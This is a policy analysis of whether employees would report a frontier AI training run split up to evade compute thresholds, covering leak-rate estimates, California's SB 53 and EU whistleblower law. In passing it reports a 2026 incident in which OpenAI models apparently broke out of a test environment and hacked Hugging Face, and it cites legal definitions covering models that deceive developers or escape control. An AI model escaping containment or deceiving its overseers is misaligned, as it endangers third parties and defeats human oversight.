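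Outsiders found the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars on the road, and two of them, both Volkswagen group models, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results around March 2014. For more than a year, California's air regulator asked increasingly specific questions, and Volkswagen's staff gave false answers. Then, on 19 August 2015, one employee disobeyed supervisors and told the regulator that the cars controlled emissions differently in tests than on the road. According to the statement of facts, no Volkswagen employee had explained this to American regulators before.

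*Der Spiegel*'s minimum of 30 people, over the roughly eight years before the road tests, makes about 240 person-years of silence towards American regulators. Under the simple model, the chance of that silence would have been less than one in 200,000 if p was 5%, 9% if p was 1%, and 79% if p was 0.1%. So either p was well below 1%, or the employees' decisions were strongly linked. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s report of a culture of collective secrecy suggests that they were linked. There is also a selection effect, because Volkswagen is famous partly for having kept its secret so long.

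Many of the people who knew of Volkswagen's emissions cheating had also helped with it, and had good reason to be afraid. Prosecutors indicted six executives and employees, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Most of the dozen people aware of the concealment in a split run would be in a similar position, since they include those who ordered it and those who prepared the filings.

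After the scandal became public, the company gave employees a deadline to testify to its internal investigation without fear of repercussions. IndustryWeek's *VW* reports that around 50 came forward. It isn't clear how many had known about the software before the scandal broke, but the response suggests fear had kept at least some of them quiet.

### Dragonfly

Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China, leaked much faster. *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* (Gallagher 2018) estimates that about 300 employees worked on it, or 0.35% of Google's staff of 88,000. Gallagher, the journalist who broke the story, got this count from sources inside the company.

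Google's leaders took precautions that a company hiding a training run might also take. They often discussed the project only in person, according to two sources quoted by The Intercept (2018), and took no written notes at high-level meetings. Some staff who knew about the project heard that they could lose their jobs if they talked about it.

The first article nevertheless appeared on 1 August 2018 and drew on leaked documents (Gallagher, 2018, *Google China Censored Search Coverage*). Managers responded by trying to cut off employees' access to anything that mentioned the project, but The Intercept kept finding sources. By November, four people who had worked on Dragonfly had spoken to its reporter. One agreed to be named, and the other three still worked at Google.

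The project ended partly because Google had not told some of its employees enough. In August, *The Intercept* revealed that the Dragonfly team was using a data analysis system that Google's privacy staff didn't know about. The privacy staff complained internally, and Google had to shut the system down. Two sources told *The Intercept* that this effectively ended work on the search engine. A company that hides a training run from its safety evaluators or lawyers could provoke a similar reaction.

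In November 2018 the internal disagreements over the project were almost two years old, so the leak came perhaps a year and a half after the project started. If 300 people knew for that whole period, there was one leak in about 450 person-years, which makes p roughly 0.2%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the team presumably grew. But this secret, too, became famous because it came out, which biases the estimate upwards.

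Two cases can't settle the value of p, but they fit together reasonably well. Dragonfly suggests about 0.2%, the recalculated FBI case about 0.4%, and Volkswagen something below 1%. For the twelve people aware of the concealment in the central case, a p between 0.2% and 1% gives a yearly chance of

1 − 0.998^12 ≈ 2% to 1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

The chance rises to 5% to 21% over the two years or so that a model might be in training and then on sale. If all 55 people who know the total also understood that the company was hiding it, the yearly chance would be 10% to 42%. These numbers are rough. The Dragonfly figure is also for a leak to a journalist, and an employee who would talk to a reporter won't necessarily write to a regulator.

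### What past whistleblowers had in common

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* has more evidence on who reports, though not on how often people do. Ethan Beri of the University of Oxford and Mauricio Baker of RAND drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project (an American organisation that supports whistleblowers) and one from Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker filled in 58 fields for each case from interviews, newspaper articles and academic sources. Where they could not establish a fact, they gave a range. For example, 17 of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation and three more may have, so the share is 57–67%.

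At least 90% of the whistleblowers had what Beri and Baker call complete knowledge, meaning that they understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. This is a reason to use the small values of N. The people in the sample were much more like a lawyer who knows that the parts form one run, and that the filing leaves two of them out, than like an engineer who finds it slightly odd that his half-trained model came from another team.

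At least 87% appeared to have a moral motive, often mixed with others. A third or more had a grudge, and 27% had a financial incentive. Beri and Baker tried not to take people's flattering accounts of themselves at face value, and a separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers also found integrity, justice and altruism to be the main motives. This may be bad news for a regulator that wants to hear about split runs. Fraud and safety violations, the most common kinds of wrongdoing in the sample, have victims who are easy to identify. A compute total missing from a filing hurts nobody directly. An employee who thinks very large models could be catastrophic may be outraged by it, but a colleague who thinks 10^26 is an arbitrary number probably won't be.

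At least 67% made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. In the simple model, a person who has kept quiet for three years is as likely to speak in the fourth year as in the first, but this finding suggests otherwise. If p falls with time, the multi-year figures above are too high for a fixed group of people. New arrivals would then matter more, because each would start in the year when people are most likely to speak.

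Half of the first reports went to somebody inside the organisation. By the last report, at least 83% of the whistleblowers had reported to someone outside it. A company that receives an internal complaint about a split run may therefore have time to correct the filing, or to put pressure on the employee, before a regulator hears of it.

Retaliation was common. Between 20% and 30% of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unfairly, and 43–57% suffered damage to their careers. Before reporting, at least 43% had been held back by fear of retaliation, at least 47% by worry about what others would think of them, and at least 40% by doubts that anyone would act on the report. These people all reported anyway, so such worries are presumably at least as common among those who stayed silent.

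The main limitation, which Beri and Baker acknowledge, is that their sample contains only people who reported successfully. Even if most whistleblowers had complete knowledge, it doesn't follow that most people with complete knowledge become whistleblowers. At Volkswagen, dozens of people apparently knew for years without telling an American regulator. The sample also favours famous cases. Only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to anonymous sources making less memorable stories. With only 30 cases, each person accounts for more than three percentage points.

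### Would AI staff be different?

Employees of AI companies have some unusual reasons to keep quiet. Beri and Baker note that whistleblowers at the leading developers might be giving up very lucrative careers, and that the industry is tight-knit, so a person who reports an employer may also lose friends and future colleagues. Many employees also own shares in the company, which a scandal could make less valuable. These pressures would lower p for everybody at once, and that kind of dependence makes large headcounts misleading.

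Some AI employees, however, are willing to speak publicly about the risks of what they build. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to create anonymous channels for concerns about risk, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the employees were not yet regulated. That objection is weaker for a split run, because hiding one can now break the law.

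The signatures also show that current employees were cautious. Five of the thirteen signatories still worked at one of the two companies, and four of those five withheld their names. Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026.

Letters like these are much weaker evidence than a report would be. A signatory only has to agree with a general demand, usually alongside others, and doesn't have to reveal a confidential fact or accuse a particular manager of breaking the law. The company can disagree with the letter without investigating or punishing anybody. A person who reports a split run has to be right about the facts, and she may be the only possible source of the information, so her employer may be able to identify her even if the regulator never names her.

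Employees who want to object may also have nothing to report, since the people who sign letters are not necessarily the ones who see the compute budget or the filings. I would raise p slightly for a company where many employees have signed, because it suggests that they take the risks seriously and that colleagues might support someone who spoke. I wouldn't raise it more because hundreds of Google employees knew about Dragonfly before August 2018, yet the protests and resignations that The Intercept (2019) describes came only after the story was public.

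## What does California's SB 53 protect?

Fear of retaliation held back many of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, although they all eventually reported. SB 53 is meant to reduce that fear. Besides its transparency rules, it adds sections 1107 to 1107.2 to California's Labor Code, which strongly protect a small group of employees at frontier developers. Most of that group work on safety, but in the central headcount only four of the 55 people who know a split run's total are safety evaluators. An older statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects all other employees, but only when they report a breach of the law. Many contractors have no protection under either statute.

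### Who may report, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (its trained parameters) and this causes injury or property damage, the developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt, or a catastrophic risk materializes. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

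It is not yet clear how many employees this definition covers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out that a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, since theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. That could be a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading would include only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI leans towards the broad reading and thinks a court may have to decide. The Act helps employees a little, because courts must interpret it liberally.

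The list of incidents determines which jobs are covered, but it doesn't limit what a covered employee may report. Even if nobody has been hurt, a covered employee can report that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger", or that the developer has violated the transparency rules.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

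- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from already public information, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Under Section 1107.2, a fall in the value of equity is not property damage, so a crash in a company's share price doesn't count toward the $1 billion threshold.

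A covered employee may take either kind of report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her at work, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists are not on the list. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) finds it unclear whether the Act means California's Attorney General or the federal one, and whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". The first doubt seems minor. The Act requires the Attorney General to send California's Legislature yearly figures on these reports, which suggests it means California's, and the federal Attorney General would be a federal authority anyway. The second is a real gap, which LawAI also notes, and a covered employee who wrote only to a U.S. senator might not be protected.

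To be protected, an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows a danger or a violation. The law protects her even if she turns out to be wrong.

### Contracts, notices and the anonymous channel

A frontier developer may not make or enforce a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. It also may not enter into a contract that would prevent the employee from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5.

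SB 53 addresses part of the complaint behind the "Right to Warn" letter. William Saunders, who signed the letter after resigning from OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they agreed not to criticise the company, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Under SB 53, such an agreement could not lawfully stop a covered employee from reporting to the Attorney General. The law might well still allow a ban on criticising the company in public, and according to Luskin it still allows agreements that send disputes to private arbitration.

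The developer must also tell covered employees about their rights. It can keep a notice on display in every workplace, give new staff an equivalent notice and remind remote staff periodically. Or it can write to every covered employee at least once a year and make sure each of them acknowledges the letter. A company that chooses the letter must either decide who is covered or write to everybody. An employee who received a letter could use it as evidence that the company regarded her as covered.

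Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Employees need only a good-faith belief in what they report. The company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but not with any officer or director accused in the report concerned.

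That exception is weaker when a senior executive ordered the concealment, because an evaluator may know that a model is missing from the company's filings without knowing who decided to leave it out. If she names nobody, that executive will read her report along with the rest of the leadership. But so will any directors who didn't know about the omission, and they have their own reasons to want the filing corrected.

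LawAI raises two further problems. The channel accepts reports made in good faith, but the ban on retaliation covers only those made with reasonable cause, so an employee could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under section 1107.1. The company may also be able to work out who wrote a report, especially if only a few people can use the channel, and the Act doesn't explicitly forbid it from trying.

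### What an employee can win

Suppose a covered employee reports in May and loses her job in a round of layoffs in June. In court, she first has to show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason. The developer then has to show by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A layoff list drawn up in April with her name on it might be enough, but a manager's recollection that her work had been slipping probably wouldn't be.

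She can also ask for a temporary injunction, a court order that could, for example, stop the dismissal while the case continues. To get one, she has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The court must consider whether other covered employees would be deterred from using their rights. An appeal by the company doesn't suspend the order. If she wins the case, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

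Lawyers disagree about whether a whistleblower can also get damages. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) says relief is limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's advice to employers, warns that covered employees may sue for "any harm suffered". Luskin expects litigation because section 1107.1 doesn't mention back pay or compensation.

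Much of this disagreement is moot when the employee has reported a violation. Section 1107.1 adds its remedies to those under California's other laws, so she can also sue under section 1102.5. The law firm handbook Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains that an employer that violates section 1102.5 is liable for damages and a $10,000 civil penalty. The question remains open for an employee who reported only a danger. Luskin suggests that she might instead sue for wrongful discharge, which California's courts allow when a firing violates public policy.

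The better-known penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident or doesn't follow its own framework. It doesn't cover retaliation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, and the person who reported gets no share.

### Does section 1107.1 exclude everyone else?

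LawAI says that every employee is protected when reporting a violation of SB 53. For an ordinary engineer, that protection comes from section 1102.5, which has long protected employees in every industry who report a breach of any state or federal statute, and now covers reports about SB 53. He has no rights under section 1107.1(a), because section 1107.1 uses the words "covered employee" for both kinds of report. However, subdivision (j) of section 1107.1 expressly preserves the right of "employees who are not covered employees" to report violations.

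The older section is broader than the new one in several ways, judging by the text in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024). Employees may report to any government or law enforcement agency, including the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' risk summaries but is missing from SB 53's list of recipients. They are protected even if reporting is part of their normal job. Their employer may not punish them because it thinks they may report, or because they refused to take part in something illegal. Their next employer may not punish them for an earlier report.

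LawAI criticises SB 53 for not protecting whistleblowers' family members, who in the Bay Area often work in the same industry. The new chapter doesn't protect them, but section 1102.5 forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee because a relative made a protected report. That protection applies only if the relative reported a violation, and it doesn't cover retaliation by a spouse's unrelated employer.

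The burden of proof is just as favourable, because section 1102.6 has the same two steps as SB 53. Seyfarth notes that the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that section 1102.6 governs these cases.

The older section also has two exceptions that could matter a good deal in a split run. It does not apply to an employer's action against someone who breaches lawyer-client confidentiality, or to action over "trade secret information". The first exception affects the legal staff, who in the central headcount are three of the dozen people aware of the concealment. The second could affect almost anyone who knows the total, because an engineer would struggle to explain that three runs were one without describing the model's size, data or training schedule, and the employer would presumably call all of these trade secrets.

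A court might not let a company use the exception to hide a violation, but the wording gives the company an argument. Section 1107.1 has no such exception, so a covered employee is better off than the engineer even when both report the same violation.

### Reporting a missing document

Training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations is not in itself a catastrophic risk under SB 53. To report it as one, an employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the model could, for example, help someone release a pathogen that kills more than 50 people. Most people who know about a split run have never tested the model. LawAI expects the definition to deter potential whistleblowers because the size of a new kind of risk is hard to calculate. It adds that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, and neither would a human-directed cyberattack of any size.

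A violation is much easier to recognise. An employee can check the company's website to see whether it published a transparency report for a released model above the 10^26 threshold. At a large developer, he can also check whether the report includes the required summary of catastrophic-risk assessments. He still has to work out whether the model exceeds the threshold, but he can do that from planning documents or with arithmetic, without predicting how the model might cause deaths.

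SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management and, for large developers, about their compliance with their own framework. A false claim about compute, such as "Our largest model used 4 × 10^25 operations", might fall outside both categories. But if a company said "We have assessed all our frontier models under our framework" when it had left one out, that would be false, and an evaluator who knew of the missing model could report it.

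Timing is a bigger difficulty, because section 1107.1 covers information that the developer "has violated" the rules, and the transparency report isn't due until release. Unless a large developer's framework or risk summaries are already deficient, someone who reports during the second of three stages may be describing a plan to break the law, which neither section 1107.1 nor section 1102.5 clearly covers. They would be in a stronger position if their manager had asked them to help and they had refused, because section 1102.5 protects refusing to join an activity that "would result in" a violation.

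Section 1107.1 binds only frontier developers, and a company with no other model above the compute threshold is one only if the parts of the split run add up to a model that is. The company can answer a retaliation claim by denying that they do, and the covered employee may then have to prove it. Section 1102.5 avoids this problem because it applies to every employer and requires only reasonable cause to believe that the law was broken. A dispute over a company's status is plausible because companies needn't publish the compute figure that determines it. For the same reason, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI.

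A report about a smaller frontier developer might also achieve very little. The employee would have the same protection, but the civil penalty applies only to large developers.

### Four people who find out

Suppose four people discover that a large frontier developer in California trained one model in three parts of 4 × 10^25 operations each and released it without the required transparency report.

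The safety evaluator has the best protection. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is almost by definition "assessing" the risk of critical safety incidents, so any sensible reading of the law covers her. She can report the missing document to the Attorney General or her manager, or use the anonymous channel. However, she may know too little, because she may have had access to the model without its training records. If she knows only that a model is missing from the filings, she needs some reason to think it exceeded the threshold, which she could get from a planning document or a conversation with the person who scheduled the chips.

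She is also the only one of the four with a realistic chance of reporting a danger. If her tests show that the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, the compute total hardly matters, because the Labor Code's definition of catastrophic risk covers any "foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose model), not only those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Her employer must still be a frontier developer, which nobody disputes in this example.

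The pretraining engineer knows the total precisely but is probably not a covered employee, because his job is to make the model work. To argue that he is covered, he would need some responsibility for safety or for protecting the weights. Section 1102.5 protects him if he tells the Attorney General, another agency or his manager that the transparency report is missing. It doesn't protect him if he reports only that very large models frighten him, or if he emails a colleague on another team who has no authority over him and can't investigate the matter. LawAI thinks that any employee can "most likely" use the anonymous channel to report a violation, but a company might open it only to covered employees. The trade-secret exception is his main legal risk.

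The finance manager drew up a $135 million budget for what her superiors said was one model. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that pays for 67.5 million chip-hours, and 10^26 operations take about 56 million. She has the same rights as the engineer under section 1102.5. She probably has reasonable cause if she has the budget, the price and a note that all three projects belong to one model. If she has only three invoices and a suspicion, she may not, since the company could have spent the same money on three separate models. She can strengthen her case by asking questions internally, but this also reveals her suspicion to the company. The section gives her some protection here, because it forbids an employer to punish someone who it believes "may disclose" a violation.

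If the contractor runs his own business and advises the developer on distributed training, neither section covers him, because both protect only employees. The developer can end his contract the day after he calls the Attorney General. LawAI thinks that contractors who work full-time for one company for a long period might persuade a court that they are employees, but he would have to make that argument after losing the work and pay a lawyer to make it.

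He has a better case if a staffing firm employs him and places him at the developer, because Section 1102.5 counts a "client employer" as an employer. A client employer is, roughly, a business that gets its workers through a labour contractor. With this kind of shared liability in mind, Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers to check their contractors' practices as well as their own.

Employees of outside testing companies and cloud providers are partly protected. As worded, Section 1102.5 covers reports of violations by companies other than the employer, so it bars their employer from punishing them for reporting a customer. But the customer can switch to another company, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation companies against that. An evaluation company with one or two large customers therefore has a strong reason to discourage its staff from reporting, even if the law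 forbids it to punish them afterwards.

### How the bill became narrower

Contractors were in the bill until its last weeks. The floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a version of 2 September 2025 that protected employees and contractors. Three days later the contractors were gone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this among a dozen changes made to address the opposition's concerns, and notes that outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) lost their protection as a result. These are the changes most relevant to a split run:

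| | Earlier versions | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the new chapter protects | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | Critical risk, or false statements about managing it | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or any violation of the transparency rules |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
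| Who may redefine the companies covered | The Attorney General | The Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, would have gone further by requiring operators of large computing clusters to find out whether customers meant to train a model the bill covered. This might have created outside witnesses to a split run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The expert group he then appointed recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees, according to the Public Press.

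Several early supporters were disappointed with the result. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, told the Public Press that the narrower scope threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy complained that employees would need a "crystal ball" to show that a risk was large enough. The Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways and found that those laws protect contractors and cover safety hazards that break no law.

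Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that if too many people qualified for protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that developers had legitimate worries about their trade secrets. Wiener called the law a bold step because it protects reports about safety practices that may be legal. This goes further than California's general whistleblower law, though the state's health-care workers already had similar protection. When the newspaper asked Wiener about the September amendments, he said he couldn't recall the details.

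Business groups thought even the narrowed chapter went too far. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that existing law already protected people who report violations, and that the term "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective. They also called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

The critics are right that most of a developer's staff now have no statutory protection for reporting dangers, but they are less convincing about reports of violations. The Public Press says that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred or if they predict a catastrophe, which overlooks the second half of section 1107.1(a) and all of section 1102.5. The business groups described this part of the law more accurately. For a split run, the final text improved on the September draft in one respect, because a covered employee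 can now report a missing document, whereas the draft mentioned only false statements. The main loss was to contractors, because the amendment removed protection that no older California statute clearly replaces.

### The first year

No lawsuit or complaint under section 1107.1 appears to have become public by mid-November 2026, and there are no official figures on reports yet. The Attorney General must publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027. Those totals will cover only reports that covered employees make under the new chapter. They may omit an engineer who relies on section 1102.5, so a low number in January would be hard to interpret.

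A report to the Attorney General is fairly, but not completely, confidential. LawAI objects that the Act guarantees neither anonymity nor confidentiality for reports outside the company. But SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, and these employees may use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The Assembly committee notes that the office must keep a caller's identity confidential during its first review. After that review, the Attorney General may share a report with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before sharing it, the office must consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but this requirement doesn't mention the risk to the employee.

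It is unclear whether the Attorney General's office could investigate a split run. In 2025 the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, estimated that its work under the bill would require eight staff and about $2 million a year, a cost it said it couldn't absorb. That estimate was for a draft that also made the department responsible for incident reports. According to the floor analysis, the bill also left unclear who would enforce the whistleblower protections. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still treats the law's implementation as a set of choices for California to make.

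On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the office accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the accusations include deceptive claims about safety. The suit shows that the Attorney General will sue a large developer, which might reassure AI employees who doubt that anyone would act on their report. But OpenAI had already discussed the attack in public, so the suit is weak evidence of what the office would do with one employee's word about a training run that nobody else had noticed.

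## What does European Union law protect?

A freelance contractor who has no remedy under California's whistleblower statutes would have one in the European Union. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, whereas SB 53's new protections cover only staff responsible for certain safety risks. Member states must pass laws that meet the Directive's minimum standards, and an employee who sues relies on one of those national laws, such as France's or Ireland's. The Directive has applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

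The main limit on EU protection is geographical, because many of the people who would know about a split run probably work in the United States. The EU can offer them a confidential place to report, but probably no remedy if their employer finds out and retaliates.

### Who the Directive covers

European Union law protects employees, self-employed people, shareholders, directors, volunteers and trainees, as well as anyone working under the supervision of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. In a split run, that would include a freelance specialist in distributed training and a technician at the cloud company. People keep their protection after they leave a job, and applicants are protected if they learned of the breach during recruitment.

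The Directive also protects people and businesses that could suffer because of someone else's report. They include colleagues, relatives, a "facilitator" who helps the whistleblower in confidence, and any company the whistleblower owns or works for. For example, a developer might drop an outside testing company because one of the company's evaluators reported a hidden model. The Directive's list of forbidden retaliation includes ending a contract for services early, so the testing company could have its own claim, which SB 53 does not give it.

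Lawyers are a partial exception because the Directive leaves legal professional privilege intact. Countries differ on how far that privilege covers a company's own lawyers. Privilege could stop some of the people who know most about the concealment from reporting it. The Directive also leaves the rules on classified information unchanged.

### What a person must believe, and whom to tell

To be protected, the person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it falls within the Directive's scope. A reasonable suspicion is enough, and she keeps her protection if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

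The information can be about a breach that has not happened yet but is "very likely to occur", or about an attempt to conceal one. This helps someone who speaks up during a run. In California, the same person might have to wait until the developer "has violated" the law.

The European Union requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days, and give feedback within three months after that. Member states are supposed to encourage workers to use this channel first when the company can deal with the problem and the workers don't fear retaliation, but an engineer can go straight to a national authority instead. The authority also has seven days to acknowledge the report, and normally three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. Article 6 protects people who report to an EU body, such as the European Commission,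 under the same conditions as those who report to a national authority.

The rules for going public are much narrower. A person who posts the story online or hands it to a newspaper has the Directive's protection in any of these situations:

- she has already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in time;
- she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage;
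- she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

A missing notification is unlikely to count as an imminent danger unless the model itself is dangerous. The risk that someone will destroy evidence is a better ground for going public about a hidden run, but a court might ask why the employee didn't give the evidence to the Commission before it could disappear. Leaks to a journalist revealed Google's Dragonfly project. A European employee who leaked a split run in the same way would take a considerable legal risk, except where national press-freedom law protects sources separately.

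### After the report

The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, bad references, withheld training, ostracism, reputational harm on social media and industry-wide blacklisting. It also covers threats and failed attempts to retaliate.

In court, the employee has to show that she reported and then suffered a detriment. The court must then presume that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". The employee has less to prove at the start than in California, where she must first show that her report contributed to the dismissal. California may then be stricter with the employer, because California law requires "clear and convincing" evidence, while the Directive sets no standard of proof.

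People who report anonymously still qualify for protection if their employer later identifies them, but to benefit from the presumption they have to prove that they made the report. The employer may also argue that it couldn't have retaliated against someone whose identity it didn't know.

The remedies must include full compensation and, where appropriate, interim relief while the case continues. Member states must also penalise employers that retaliate, obstruct a report or bring vexatious lawsuits.

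Confidentiality agreements are a bigger worry for many AI employees, since almost everything they could report about a training run is secret. Under Article 21 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive, a person is not liable for breaking a restriction on disclosure if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach covered by the directive. The article also makes disclosing trade secrets lawful under those conditions. California's section 1102.5, by contrast, makes an exception to its protections for trade secrets.

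The word "necessary" still limits what an engineer can hand over. The training schedule and the message linking the parts of the run would probably qualify, but he would struggle to explain why he also sent the entire code base. He also isn't liable for how he obtained the documents, unless obtaining them was itself a crime, such as breaking into a colleague's account.

No contract can waive these rights, not even an agreement to take future disputes to private arbitration. SB 53 still appears to allow such agreements.

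### How Article 87 brings in the AI Act

The Directive covers only certain areas of EU law, such as product safety, public procurement and data protection. Article 87 of the more recent AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, extends the Directive to reports of infringements of that Act and to the people who make them.

Article 87 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission had warned that, until then, people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act would have no legal protection against retaliation (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025). The warning did not apply to matters that other EU laws already covered, including product safety, consumer protection and information security (Law Society Gazette, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, 2025).

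*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) went further. In it, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which connects AI employees with lawyers and other support, argued that the AI Act is itself a product safety law and so already fell under the Directive. That argument could still matter to someone who reported in June 2026 and lost her job in October. Her protection under the Directive depends on what she had reason to believe when she reported, and in June the Commission was saying that the Directive did not cover most AI Act reports.

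### A split that stays within the letter of the law

Most split runs would break the letter of the AI Act, because the compute of all the parts counts towards the threshold. A company that divides a run among several sites or accounts and doesn't send the required notification has broken the law. Its employees can report the omission without having to argue about the purpose of the rule.

The question is harder if a developer trains a model to just below the threshold and a formally separate company then trains it past the threshold. If the second company was acting on the developer's behalf, the Commission's guidelines don't treat it as independent. If the relationship is less clear, the developer might have a plausible argument that it owed no notification.

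Article 5 of the Directive seems to cover a split training run. It defines breaches as acts or omissions that are unlawful, or that "defeat the object or the purpose of the rules". The European Union also lets people report arrangements meant to obtain a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of corporate tax law, so the drafters had avoidance in mind as well as illegality. Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute and AIWI's founder Karl Koch also conclude, in a guide for potential whistleblowers, that people can report attempts to get around the letter of the law.

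The employer could reply in two ways. One is that Article 87 covers "infringements of this Regulation", and an arrangement that complies with every article infringes nothing. This argument is weak because Article 87 applies the whole Directive, presumably including its definition of a breach. An employee would also need only reasonable grounds to think the Directive covered her report. But no court appears to have ruled on the point.

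The employer's better reply is that companies are free to stay below a numerical threshold. Like a driver who keeps just under the speed limit, a developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 operations to avoid the extra duties has not defeated the rule's purpose. The purpose argument works only if a single model received more than 10^25 operations and the company arranged the work to hide this.

Even if the employee wins this argument, Article 5 of the Directive only protects her. It doesn't make the arrangement illegal under the AI Act, so the Commission couldn't fine the company merely because the arrangement counts as a breach under the Directive. Her report could still be useful, because Article 52 of the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities and its number of users.

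The duty to notify can begin before training does, but a company could also argue that it doesn't apply to an unreleased model. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, in the copy kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. An employee doesn't have to settle this question if the company plans to sell the model in Europe without notifying anyone, because a breach is then very likely. Protection is much less certain if the company plans to use the model only internally. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise solely from internal use.

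### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened its own channel for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025. AIWI, which gave limited advice on the channel's policies, calls it the world's first whistleblower channel dedicated to AI.

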